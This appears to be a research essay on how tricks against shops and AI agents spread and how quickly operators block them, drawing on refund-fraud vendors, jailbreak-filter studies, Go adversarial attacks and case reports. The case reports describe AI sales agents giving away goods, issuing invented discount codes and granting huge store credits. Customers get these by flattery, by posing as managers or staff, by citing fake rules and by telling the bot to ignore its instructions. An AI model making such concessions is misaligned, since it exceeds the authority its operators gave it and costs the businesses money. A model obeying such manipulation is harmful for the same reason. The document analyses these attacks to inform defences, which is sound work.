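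Refund vendors have been looking for customers beyond the fraud forums. PYMNTS's *Retailers Battle $101 Billion Returns Fraud Plague* notes that by 2024 they were advertising on Reddit and TikTok as well as Telegram. *Fraud markets are now selling finished trips to consumers* (Maimon, 2026) describes a similar change in travel fraud, where sellers used to supply stolen data and instructions to other fraudsters but increasingly sell the finished result to the public. Maimon tested one seller by buying a flight at half price for $52. If refund vendors become as easy to use as a discount travel site, the need to know the technique will limit its spread much less than it does now.

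Leonardo Vidal, a defendant in an American court case, learned refund fraud from another seller and then sold it himself, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second defendant in organized refunding fraud ring sentenced to 30 months*. His Telegram channel had 2,800 subscribers and brought in more than 3,000 refunds, worth at least $5.3 million, during one eight-month period. Investigators established these figures, so they are more reliable than screenshots. Vidal later bought the other seller's channel and then sold both to someone else, so a channel can keep its audience after the vendor leaves.

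### Patched methods and secret ones

Companies' updates stop some refund methods, and the people who depend on those methods then look for others. Refunders call a shop or method "patched" when the company has fixed the weakness, and they often ask whether a shop is "still good". Vendors add shops to their lists and suspend others. One refunder decided against claiming that a parcel was missing, because the courier had photographed it at the door. A vendor who wanted to test a new approach on Amazon in three countries asked volunteers for a non-refundable fee of 100 plus 15 percent of any refund.

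This gives a vendor a reason to keep a good method secret. Suppose a vendor arranges ten $1,000 refunds a week and keeps 20 percent, or $2,000. If selling the method as a guide led the shop to block it ten weeks sooner, the vendor would lose $20,000 in fees. At $180 a copy, the vendor would have to sell more than 110 copies to make up for that, even before the buyers started competing for clients.

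Vendors' advertisements fit this reasoning. They typically list shops, order limits and fees, and some ask clients to write privately even to learn which shops are available. The limits on order value probably also help preserve methods, because expensive claims are more likely to trigger an investigation. Secrecy has little value, though, if a method is about to fail anyway. When one vendor had help from a Walmart employee, members of the channel were told to order quickly because it wouldn't last.

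Secrecy slows a trick's spread but also makes it harder for the company to discover, so its effect on the company is not obvious. In the logistic example, if only the speed of spread r and the date of the fix T change, the total gain from generosity has the form

(1/r) × F(rT)

where F is a fixed function. Whether the operator ends up ahead therefore depends only on rT, which measures how many doubling periods pass before the fix. The break-even point is about eleven of them. That is 33 days if exploiters initially double every three days, and 132 days if they double every twelve. If secrecy delays the fix by the same factor as it slows the spread, a profit stays a profit and a loss stays a loss, but either one grows by that factor. Secrecy turns a profit into a loss only if it delays the fix by a larger factor than it slows the spread.

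Free tutorials spread a method faster, but the shop's investigators can read them too. Neither study recorded when a technique was first used, how many people used it each week and when the shop stopped it, so the forum records don't show which effect is larger. Direct measurements of how long published tricks keep working come from computer security and from tests of AI models.

### Lawsuits and arrests

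Exploiters lose nothing when a shop refuses a refund, but they can be sued or sent to prison. In September 2025 Amazon sued five refund groups in the United States and Britain. All five either shut down or publicly promised to stop targeting the company, according to Amazon's *Exposing the criminal networks behind refund fraud*. Amazon also reports that many other channels closed after it acted against one major group. The company has an interest in making its lawsuits look effective, and a group that stops targeting Amazon may move to another shop.

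Button and colleagues found that the indictment of ten members of the Artemis Refund Group, a large American network, caused temporary panic among vendors. Most of the refunders they studied thought that the police had no interest in them or that the penalties would be light. Law enforcement agencies took down both forums in early 2025, but Cracked was back online by April.

Going after a vendor can stop many more false claims than going after an individual user. Amazon's *Operation Chargeback* reports that Artemis, now closed, had used 249 customer accounts to get more than $774,000 from the company. Vidal's channel handled even more. A fraudster who works alone with a free tutorial is harder to find and hardly worth prosecuting, although Amazon has also sent warning letters to the five groups' users.

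The courts are slow to punish refund fraud, and by the time they sentence a seller, a shop has either fixed the original weakness or been losing money to it for years. The group behind Noir's Luxury Refunds, a Telegram channel with over 5,900 followers at its peak, operated from July 2020 to July 2022, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Members of “Noir’s Luxury Refunds” Telegram Channel Sentenced to Prison* reported a new sentence in April 2026. Another seller ran a refund service from 2016 to 2021 and received 42 months in prison in May 2025, according to the IRS's *Pennsylvania man sentenced to prison for fraudulent refund scheme* (2025).

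A punishment that comes years later can still deter people who expect it, but if it is unlikely, it has to be large. A client who gets a $1,000 refund and pays a 25 percent fee gains $750. If the chance of being caught and fined is one in a hundred, the fine would have to be about $75,000 to cancel that gain. At the same odds, a $2,000 fine would be enough for someone who talks an AI agent into a $20 credit, but few companies would go to court over $20, and many such users have done nothing worse than ask for the credit.

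## Measurements of how long shared tricks outlast updates

The refund forums could not show how long each trick lasted, but jailbreaks, the prompts people write to make a chatbot break its safety rules, have better-dated records. During 2023 people posted jailbreaks on public websites, voted on them and copied them word for word, so researchers can date them and run the same prompt against older and newer defences.

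A jailbreak is much more like a message that makes a shop's agent disregard its instructions than like a false claim about a broken parcel. Many jailbreaks share long, peculiar passages that a filter can learn to recognise, whereas "my parcel arrived broken" reads the same whether or not it is true. A chatbot's operator can also see from the reply that something went wrong, but a shop usually can't tell from a refund. Figures for jailbreaks therefore probably make filtering look easier than it would be for false refund claims. Shops have other defences, though, such as capping refunds or checking the customer's past orders.

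*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of 55 widely shared jailbreaks against successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The June 2023 version had little effect on their success rates, but the November version cut the rate for 39 of them to below 10 percent. One of the most effective jailbreaks had been online for more than 240 days, although a prompt can stay online after it stops working.

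### How quickly a filter goes out of date

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a filter keeps catching jailbreaks as new ones replace old ones. The researchers assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. Privacy rules kept them from using the chatbot companies' own traffic, so they used votes on the website JailbreakChat to estimate which jailbreaks people were using. Users of the site voted for prompts that worked and against those that did not. The researchers recovered 76 usable prompts and a history of the votes from the Internet Archive's copies of the site.

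The researchers assumed two kinds of user. A novice picks a prompt with probability proportional to its net votes, v, because popular prompts are easiest to find. An experienced user follows trends and picks in proportion to dv/dt, the rate at which a prompt gains votes. For each day they drew ten prompts, each equally likely to be picked by a novice or an experienced user. Suppose one prompt has 900 votes and gains one a day, while another has 100 votes and gains nine a day. Novices pick the first 90 percent of the time and experienced users pick it 10 percent of the time, so each prompt makes up half of the sample.

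Votes only roughly measure how often a prompt is used, since someone may vote for it once and use it every day. The researchers also ignored each prompt's votes before its peak day, when it went viral, and treated that day as its first appearance. Because this removes the early growth, the data can't be used to estimate how fast tricks spread (r, the growth rate in the logistic model), though they are evidence about how defences age.

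The researchers trained the filter, a small language model, on the first month of data and set it to raise false alarms on one in 1,000 harmless prompts. At first it missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks, but after nine months without an update it missed 5.5 percent. Over the whole period it missed about 4 percent.

Retraining the filter every week cut this to 0.3 percent. Each week the current filter labelled the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and the researchers retrained it with those unchecked labels added. This worked as well as having a human label every prompt. Piet and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks changing slowly enough from week to week that the filter labelled nearly all the new ones correctly.

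These figures hardly support the idea that users spread tricks faster than updates can block them. Even the nine-month-old filter caught about 19 in 20 jailbreaks. In the earlier shop example, where the ceiling share was 20 percent, a filter that good would let only 1.1 percent of users succeed, well below the 6.25 percent threshold.

That calculation assumes each exploiter tries once. If a refused user could reword the message and have a fresh 5.5 percent chance each time, about half would succeed within twelve attempts, and the share of successful exploiters would be near 10 percent. Real attempts are not independent, but a shop that relies on a filter needs to limit retries too.

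The study leaves out this kind of persistence. Piet and colleagues assumed that users don't know about the filter, or at least don't rewrite their prompts to get past it. No jailbreaker in the data had encountered the filter, so the filter's decline came from changes in which prompts were popular. They also considered only human-written jailbreaks that fit into one message and work for many different harmful requests. If the filter were in real use, people would see which wordings fail, and it would probably decline faster.

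Self-training also depended on having enough human-labelled data at the start. The researchers repeated the test with only one week of such data, this time allowing false alarms on three in 1,000 harmless prompts. A filter that they never retrained missed 4.5 percent of jailbreaks. The table shows the results for retrained filters.

| Retrained | Missed, using the filter's own labels | Missed, using human labels |
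| --- | --- | --- |
| Every week | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Every month | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |

When the initial data was poor, retraining every two months on the filter's own labels was no better than doing nothing. A shop may well have this problem, because it rarely finds out which refund claims were false and so starts with few reliable labels.

Constant retraining may be unnecessary where reliable labels exist. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares three retraining policies for malware classifiers, which also go out of date. Classifiers retrained only after a statistical test found that the data had changed were much more accurate than those never retrained, and only slightly less accurate than those retrained on a fixed schedule.

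A completely new kind of trick is harder to catch. Piet and colleagues tested their filter, which is retrained weekly, on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the data. Among attacks that drew a harmful reply, it caught 10 percent of one kind and 14 percent of the other.

They therefore built a second defence, which checks what a message does rather than how it is worded. When a chatbot gives a harmful reply, a program separates the suspected trick from the user's request and tries the trick with ten other harmful requests on a test model. If the replies contain at least five different kinds of harm, the program flags the message. This caught 51 and 79 percent of the same attacks. It missed more of the ordinary jailbreaks than the filter did, and it wrongly flagged one in 100 harmless prompts.

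A shop could use the same idea to detect messages that override an agent's instructions. It could replay a suspicious message to a test copy of the agent, with an order that deserves no refund, and see whether it grants one. This test wouldn't detect a plain lie, because the agent would be right to give a refund if the story were true.

### Days to change a filter, months to retrain a model

Piet and colleagues note that a chatbot's safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks, while an operator can update a separate filter every week. Whether users can spread a trick before an update blocks it therefore depends largely on whether blocking it requires new safety training or only a filter update.

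Recent repairs to the software and safeguards around a model have been quick. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. The centre's testers combined the flaws with a message that hijacked the agent, and could then take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the centre's report. The security company Aurascape reported a different flaw in ChatGPT's agent feature on August 4, 2025, and OpenAI patched it within two weeks. According to SecurityWeek, researchers disclosed another flaw in OpenAI's agents on June 4, 2026, and the company had fixed it by June 8.

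Between May and August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and met the company's staff about once a week. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, the company changed its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some filters. Towards the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a jailbreak that worked on any request, and their failed attempts set off many warnings. OpenAI expects that it would have banned a real attacker's account before they found one.

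All these times are measured from when somebody told the company, so they leave out the part of the update lag before anyone noticed. In the earlier example, where exploiters pass the threshold after about 19.5 days, a four-day repair would come in time only if someone noticed the trick by about day 15, when 2.8 percent of users are exploiting the agent. A six-month retraining would come far too late even if someone noticed on the first day.

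A failing filter can be hard to notice. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a filter's accuracy can fall from 95 to 80 percent without producing any error message, and that periodic checks may reveal the drop only after days or weeks. He tested a monitor that tracks changes in the scores a filter gives to incoming messages. It correctly raised an alarm in about 87 percent of trials, after about 40 messages on average.

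That would take less than an hour at a shop with 1,000 messages a day. But the change was easy to see because most messages in the changed data were harmful. A new refund trick might appear in one message out of 1,000. False alarms also became more than five times as common with varied, realistic traffic, unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

An operator can shorten the lag by looking for tricks itself. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker trained to search for weaknesses in the company's browser agent, so that the company can patch them before anyone else uses them. A shop could similarly pay people, or run another AI agent, to try to talk its agent into refunds.

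Once an operator knows about a problem, it can first try the repair that takes the least work. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes such a procedure for safety filters. When a monitor raises an alarm, people label a sample of recent messages, and the operator uses some of them to adjust small add-on programs that interpret the main filter's output. The operator then tests the adjusted version on messages it set aside, and adopts it only if it catches nearly as many attacks as before without blocking many more harmless users. If no version passes, people label more messages, and the operator retrains the main filter only as a last resort.

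### What a new model version changes

The gap between model releases has shrunk. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That is about one every two weeks, far more often than OpenAI made major updates to ChatGPT's model before the flattery problem in 2025.

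A company may work on several models at once, so a two-week gap between releases doesn't mean that it can fix a weakness by retraining in two weeks. Releases also have purposes other than fixing weaknesses. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model as a cheaper way to do complex coding and analysis. The developer may not know about a refund trick that works on a particular shop.

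Even a model that a developer trains from scratch may keep the old weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested this with 150 small language models. For each of 25 collections of training text, they used three base models that differed only in the random choices made during pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from text. They then gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

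| What differed between two models | Correlation between the prompts that worked | Best trick was the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of the safety training | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |

The second column compares how often each prompt worked on the two models, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The third column covers 91 reusable tricks that the researchers combined with different harmful requests. Almost the same prompts worked after the safety training was repeated. A new pretraining run changed which trick worked best in most cases but did not make the model much safer against known tricks. The most effective tenth of prompts on one model worked 93 percent as often on a model from another run.

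Someone with a list of twenty tricks would therefore lose little when a shop switched to a new model, though they might have to try several to find the best one. The shop could no longer rely on its earlier tests to identify the most dangerous trick. The models in this study were tiny by current standards, and the researchers never trained them against the prompts that had worked. A developer who did that would probably do better, at least against those prompts.

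### A weakness in Go that survived its fixes

The board game Go is the clearest case of developers training a program against a known trick. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human. They trained a second program only to beat KataGo, by having it play many games against a fixed copy.

The attacking program first learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule that kept KataGo from passing while a pass might still affect the result. The attacking program then lost all 1,000 test games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

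After retraining, the attacker found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until about one move before the capture. This worked in 97 percent of games, even when KataGo examined 4,096 possible continuations before each move. The attacker otherwise played terribly and lost to human amateurs.

Finding the ring trick took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had used it in the three years since the program's release. Copying it was much easier. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then used the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other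 people later beat several other Go programs with the same trick.

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began adding positions with such rings to its training. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the latest version. But after more training, the attacker found slightly different rings that worked. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports further attacks on later versions.

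| KataGo version | Continuations examined per move | Games won by a newly trained ring attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, before the fix | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The May 2024 version had trained on positions from the attacks that beat its predecessor, but a new variation of those attacks still beat it more than half the time. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different internal design, which lost 78 percent of its games to a ring attack. A human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

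The attacker and the defender then took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender could beat every earlier attacker. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81 percent of games when the defender examined 512 continuations per move, but in only 4 percent when the defender examined 4,096. The training had made the defender harder to beat, as long as it could examine enough continuations.

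Stopping any single attack took little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. But the defender learned each shape of ring separately, while a human beginner who has seen one can easily avoid the rest. Similarly, a shop that trains its agent to reject one false story about a courier may find that the agent still accepts the story when a customer changes the courier's name or blames the warehouse.

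The rule against early passing held because it removed the move that the trick needed, however the attacker set it up. Holding an account's third refund for a human, as in the earlier example of a permission, works similarly. Customers can still look for something the refund rule doesn't cover, as the staff who used Anthropic's office shop did when they moved on from discounts. The refund rule also makes a customer whose third parcel really did break wait, whereas the ban on passing had no such drawback for KataGo.

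## Case reports: AI agents talked into discounts and refunds

Since 2023, customers have talked several companies' AI agents into discounts and free goods, and some have posted the conversations online. These cases involve real companies, unlike the tests on jailbreak filters and Go programs, so they can show whether anyone paid for the concession, whether other users copied the trick and how soon the company stopped it. But they don't reveal how often this happens, because few people post screenshots of refusals.

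### The one-dollar Tahoe

In December 2023, Chris White, a software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealership, when he noticed that the site's chatbot ran on ChatGPT. He tested it by asking for code, which it wrote, and posted screenshots on Mastodon. Within hours someone else had copied them to X, where they went viral, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023).

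Other users then tried to get discounts. Chris Bakke told the chatbot to agree with everything the customer said and to call its answers legally binding, and it agreed to sell him a 2024 Tahoe for one dollar. Colin Fraser posed as a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. It offered him a smaller car for $17,300, down from $18,633, with a weekend at a resort included, according to the technology news site The Decoder. There is no sign that anyone got a cheap car. The dealership refused to honour the sale of the Tahoe, which can cost over $76,000 with every extra, according to Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot into ‘selling’ him a Chevy*.

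Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, had logs of the attempts. In *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, its chief executive, Horwitz (2023), counted 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things and reported that 99 percent failed, which means about 30 worked. Several hundred dealers used Fullpath's chatbots, which together handled thousands of chats a day, so an average dealer probably had ten or twenty a day. That weekend, people playing with the Watsonville chatbot must have far outnumbered people who wanted a car.

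An audience can evidently reach an agent much faster than in the earlier example, where exploiters took almost three weeks to pass the threshold. But the 3,000 attempts don't measure how many people would use a trick that earned them money. Horwitz told Business Insider that some users kept trying for hours, so there were fewer people than attempts. Most users also seem to have wanted a funny screenshot.

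On Sunday Horwitz got an automatic message about unusual traffic on a client's website, and moments later a Fullpath employee found one of the posts. Fullpath soon shut down the chatbot on that site. The Decoder reports that around that time a user got past a new safeguard by posing as Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Fullpath also released an update that automatically bans pranksters, according to The Autopian's *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*. When The Autopian tried the chatbots about a day after the first posts, they refused nearly all requests unrelated to cars.

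The users were therefore faster than the operator, but only by a day or two, and the dealership lost no cars because of the delay. Fullpath responded quickly partly because the users who exploited its chatbot published the evidence.

The trick also failed at another Chevrolet dealer, whose chatbot refused when The Autopian asked for an electric Blazer at one dollar. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes a similar failure with Ford dealers. When hundreds of dealers rent the same chatbot, a trick that works on one may work on all, but the supplier can also protect them all with one update.

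### An 80 percent discount and who has to honour it

In February 2026, the owner of a small British business asked for legal advice on Reddit after a customer talked his website's chatbot into a huge discount. The owner's post is the only source for this story, and Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* and dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* both rely on it.

The chatbot answered questions between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m. and had worked well for over six months. Then one customer spent an hour with it. He got it to show how good it was at percentages, steered the conversation to discounts on an imaginary order and pretended to be impressed. The chatbot made up a code for 25 percent off and later raised the discount to 80 percent.

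The checkout page rejected the code because nobody had created it. The customer placed an order of more than £8,000 anyway, paid a deposit and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, although the customer threatened to sue. If £8,000 was the full price, the discount would have cost the owner about £6,400.

A limit outside the language model protected the shop, even if nobody had put it there for this purpose. No other customer is reported to have tried the same thing. An hour of flattery is a lot of work for a code that fails at the checkout, but the method is easy to teach and would be worth much more against an agent that can issue real codes.

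Hinojosa explains that whether a company has to keep its chatbot's promise depends on two kinds of authority. Actual authority covers what the company has allowed the chatbot to do. Apparent authority covers what the company's own conduct would lead a reasonable customer to think the chatbot may do. A chatbot that carries the company's name and sits on its official help page can have apparent authority to offer a discount that the company never approved. But a customer who has just ordered the chatbot to agree with everything would struggle to argue that they reasonably believed it had that authority.

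The customer in the Air Canada chatbot case, which people often mention alongside these, did not exploit anything. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. It answered that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week of buying the first, but the airline refused.

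In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The ruling was based on negligent misrepresentation, not on a contract to sell at a lower fare. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information through its chatbot, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because a chatbot is just part of the company's website.

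The airline was also slow to correct the error. About three months after the conversation, it admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt had been complaining openly for most of that time, so the delay was not due to anyone hiding a trick.

The requirement of reasonable reliance protects companies best against large, absurd promises, provided they notice before they deliver anything. For example, a dealer can refuse to hand over a Tahoe. The law does little about small refunds. If an agent immediately pays a false $20 claim, the company has already lost the money, and hardly any company would go to court to get it back.

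### A bargaining bot that held its price

Nibble is a British chatbot built to haggle. In July 2024 George McGowan, a software engineer in London, used it to buy a mattress priced at £940. He first told it to ignore its instructions and sell him the mattress for £500. It refused and made a counter-offer, and he eventually got the price down to £870 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate*).

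McGowan posted about this on X, and other users tried to trick the chatbot too. Nibble's cofounder Jamie Ettedgui said that none of them succeeded. He has an interest in saying so, but anyone who had bought the mattress for £500 would probably have posted about it. Users instead compared the prices they had reached by ordinary haggling, and one reported £862, only £8 less than McGowan's price.

The same user guessed that software outside the language model set the lowest price. If so, users could share everything they knew about persuading Nibble and still not get below that price. McGowan still expected people to share guides to the best deal. If every customer learned to ask for £862, that would become the price of the mattress, and the seller would lose money even though no one had lied. Checking for deception would not help, but the seller could raise the minimum.

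### What reaches the news

| Company | What the chatbot granted | What the customer got | Copying by others | How soon it stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chevrolet dealer | A 2024 Tahoe for $1 | Nothing | About 3,000 attempts of all kinds, 99% unsuccessful | A day or two |
| British shop | 80% off an order of over £8,000 | The deposit back | None known | Before delivery |
| Nibble's client | £70 off a £940 mattress | The agreed price | Tricks failed, haggling worked | No need to stop it |
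| Air Canada | A reduced fare claimed after travel | C$812.02 from a tribunal | None known | Three months or more |

Only one company in the table paid against its will, and the customer it paid was honest. But the four cases are not a fair sample, because they are the ones people found worth retelling. At the Chevrolet dealership, roughly 30 of 3,000 attempts succeeded, and screenshots of a handful went viral. Someone who saw only those screenshots could have thought that the chatbot agreed to everything.

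Stories also spread because they are absurd, and absurd promises are the easiest for a company to refuse. A customer who gets a $20 credit by inventing a late delivery has nothing remarkable to share, and the company may never find out. The famous cases therefore probably make it seem that AI agents agree to ruinous deals more often than they do, and they leave out most of the small concessions that companies actually pay.

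Of these companies, only Fullpath has published a count of attempts, and it wanted the number of successes to look small. It told The Autopian that it had thwarted all of more than 3,000 attempts to hack the chatbot. Horwitz instead described hundreds of failed hacks and 3,000 attempts at silliness, a few of which succeeded. A one-dollar Tahoe could be counted as either a security failure or silliness.

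### An office shop where everyone could watch

Anthropic's Project Vend, the office shop mentioned earlier, is better evidence in several ways. The company watched its agent for months, and the agent had real goods to give away. Customers talked to it in a shared channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so they could see what it had just given a colleague.

The first phase lasted about a month in spring 2025. The agent, which Anthropic named Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and chose what to stock and what to charge. Employees persuaded it to issue numerous discount codes. According to Anthropic, it then let many other people use those discounts to reduce prices it had already quoted them, and it gave some items away free, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

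This is the clearest of these cases of a concession spreading among one agent's users. It spread more easily than a refund trick would, because the second buyer needed no technique and only had to know that the first had paid less. Some of these buyers were hardly exploiters, since asking for the same price as a colleague is honest and the agent could have refused.

Other buyers claimed discounts they had never been promised. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, said that one of his staff tricked Claudius out of $200 by claiming that it had already promised a discount. According to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, such scams were common early on. Memory was one of the agent's main weaknesses in this phase, and it had no proper system for tracking its dealings with customers. A seller that can't check its past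 promises has to either accept buyers' claims about them or reject even the true ones.

One employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff a 25 percent discount when they made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would end discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Claudius had both started and stopped offering discounts because people persuaded it to, and nothing in the checkout system enforced its decision to stop.

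The shop also lost money for reasons other than exploitation. Its value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost without doing any research. Claudius also failed to take up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Anthropic does not separate the effect of these mistakes from that of the discounts, so the shop's losses can't be used to measure how much the tricks cost it.

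#### One-dollar credits and five-dollar laptops

By August 2025 Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, had seven such machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with over 500 users. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), people at each site usually tried to fool the agent several times a day. With an average of about 70 users per machine, even three attempts a day would be one for every 24 users. That is a high rate, so these customers are a poor guide to how many people in an ordinary shop would try.

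One agent announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1. A customer who saw nothing he wanted asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer praised the deal and asked for a thousand of the same. The agent gave him $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. A third ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost $493,345, against $40 in revenue.

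Here a user improved on someone else's bargain a thousandfold, too quickly for any operator to have updated the agent in time. Andon Labs did not need to, because after someone questioned whether the Happy Hour was affordable, the agent asked the company for guidance and then cancelled the orders. An operator that can undo a concession before delivering anything has much more time to react than one whose agent pays immediately.

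Good advice can also spread through a shared channel. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit target helped offset the constant pressure for concessions, and that well-meaning customers sometimes did this. In a private chat with a shop's agent, no other customers are present to object.

In another incident, the agents could see only a person's display name on Slack, so users set up a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and convinced the agent to sell Apple laptops for $5 each. The company ordered none, because a human still had to make the final purchase. As with the British shop's checkout, a step outside the agent stopped the trick.

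### Fewer discounts, more refunds

In the second phase of Project Vend, discounts fell by about 80 percent after an AI manager was added, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic also reports that the number of items given away halved. Customers may still have received much of what they had been getting, but as refunds and credits instead of discounts.

Anthropic doesn't publish the starting numbers, but a rough calculation shows what they would have to be for the total to fall. Let D be the number of discounts before the change and R the number of refunds. If a discount is worth a quarter of an item's price and a refund the whole price, cutting discounts by 80 percent saves 0.8 × 0.25 × D, or 0.2D, and tripling refunds costs another 2R. The shop gave away less overall only if

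2R < 0.2D, or R < 0.1D

which means fewer than one refund for every ten discounts at the start. Store credits would make the condition stricter. Some of the refunds may also have been owed to customers whose orders went wrong, in which case they weren't concessions at all.

The manager approved nearly 90 percent of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and refused over a hundred. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of the manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A second agent adds little protection if the same story convinces both agents.

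Set procedures worked better. When someone asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before quoting them. Its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before placing an order. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but the quotes were more realistic. A rule like this is useful because it applies whatever story the customer tells, but it relies on the model following its instructions, so it is weaker than a limit in the payment system.

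The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of the shop's results, with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October. By then, Anthropic had changed the models, tools and instructions, opened shops in New York and London, and started selling branded merchandise, some of it at good margins. The profits show that an agent can make money even with customers like these, but not which change made the difference.

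The customers also moved on from discounts to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below market value. One proposed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Another claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the manager. Claudius believed this and announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive.

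In copying models, people abandon a trick when it stops paying better than honesty, not when they get bored. But many of Anthropic's employees were playing for fun and lost interest as the novelty faded. A person who makes $1,000 from each false refund claim is unlikely to tire of it. The employees' move to new tricks may carry over better to ordinary shops, since refund fraudsters also switch methods when a shop blocks one.

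### Seventy journalists and one vending machine

With its own staff losing interest, Anthropic looked for new people to attack the agent. In mid-November 2025 it lent a vending machine to The Wall Street Journal for three weeks. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by the Journal columnist Joanna Stern, describes how the newsroom bankrupted the machine.

The first version again ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. While only a handful of people were in its Slack channel, the agent refused to sell cigarettes and said it would never order a PlayStation 5. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours persuading the agent, in more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. Rob Barry, the paper's head of data journalism, then cited a made-up company rule and told the agent to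 stop charging, and it set every price to zero.

Around the same time, the agent approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away, although Stern later returned the PlayStation. It ended up more than $1,000 in the red. In this version a human had to approve each purchase, but that only protects a business if the approver wants to protect it, and here the approver was Stern, who had agreed to find out what the agent would do.

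The agent could have done worse with many users than with few even if nobody copied anyone else's technique, because more users make more attempts. If each user has a 1 percent chance of finding an argument that makes everything free, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent, with five users and 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50 percent, with 70. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that another cause was the growing record of conversations and instructions, which made it harder for the model to keep track of its goals.

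The newsroom also differed from the shops in the copying models because the first person to succeed changed the price for everyone. In those models, each exploiter takes something only for themselves and the rest pay full price. One exploiter among the newsroom's 70 people was enough, although that is only 1.4 percent of users, well below the 6.25 percent threshold in the earlier example. This danger exists wherever one conversation can alter prices or rules for other customers. The Chevrolet chatbot did not change its prices for everyone, so each user had to repeat the trick.

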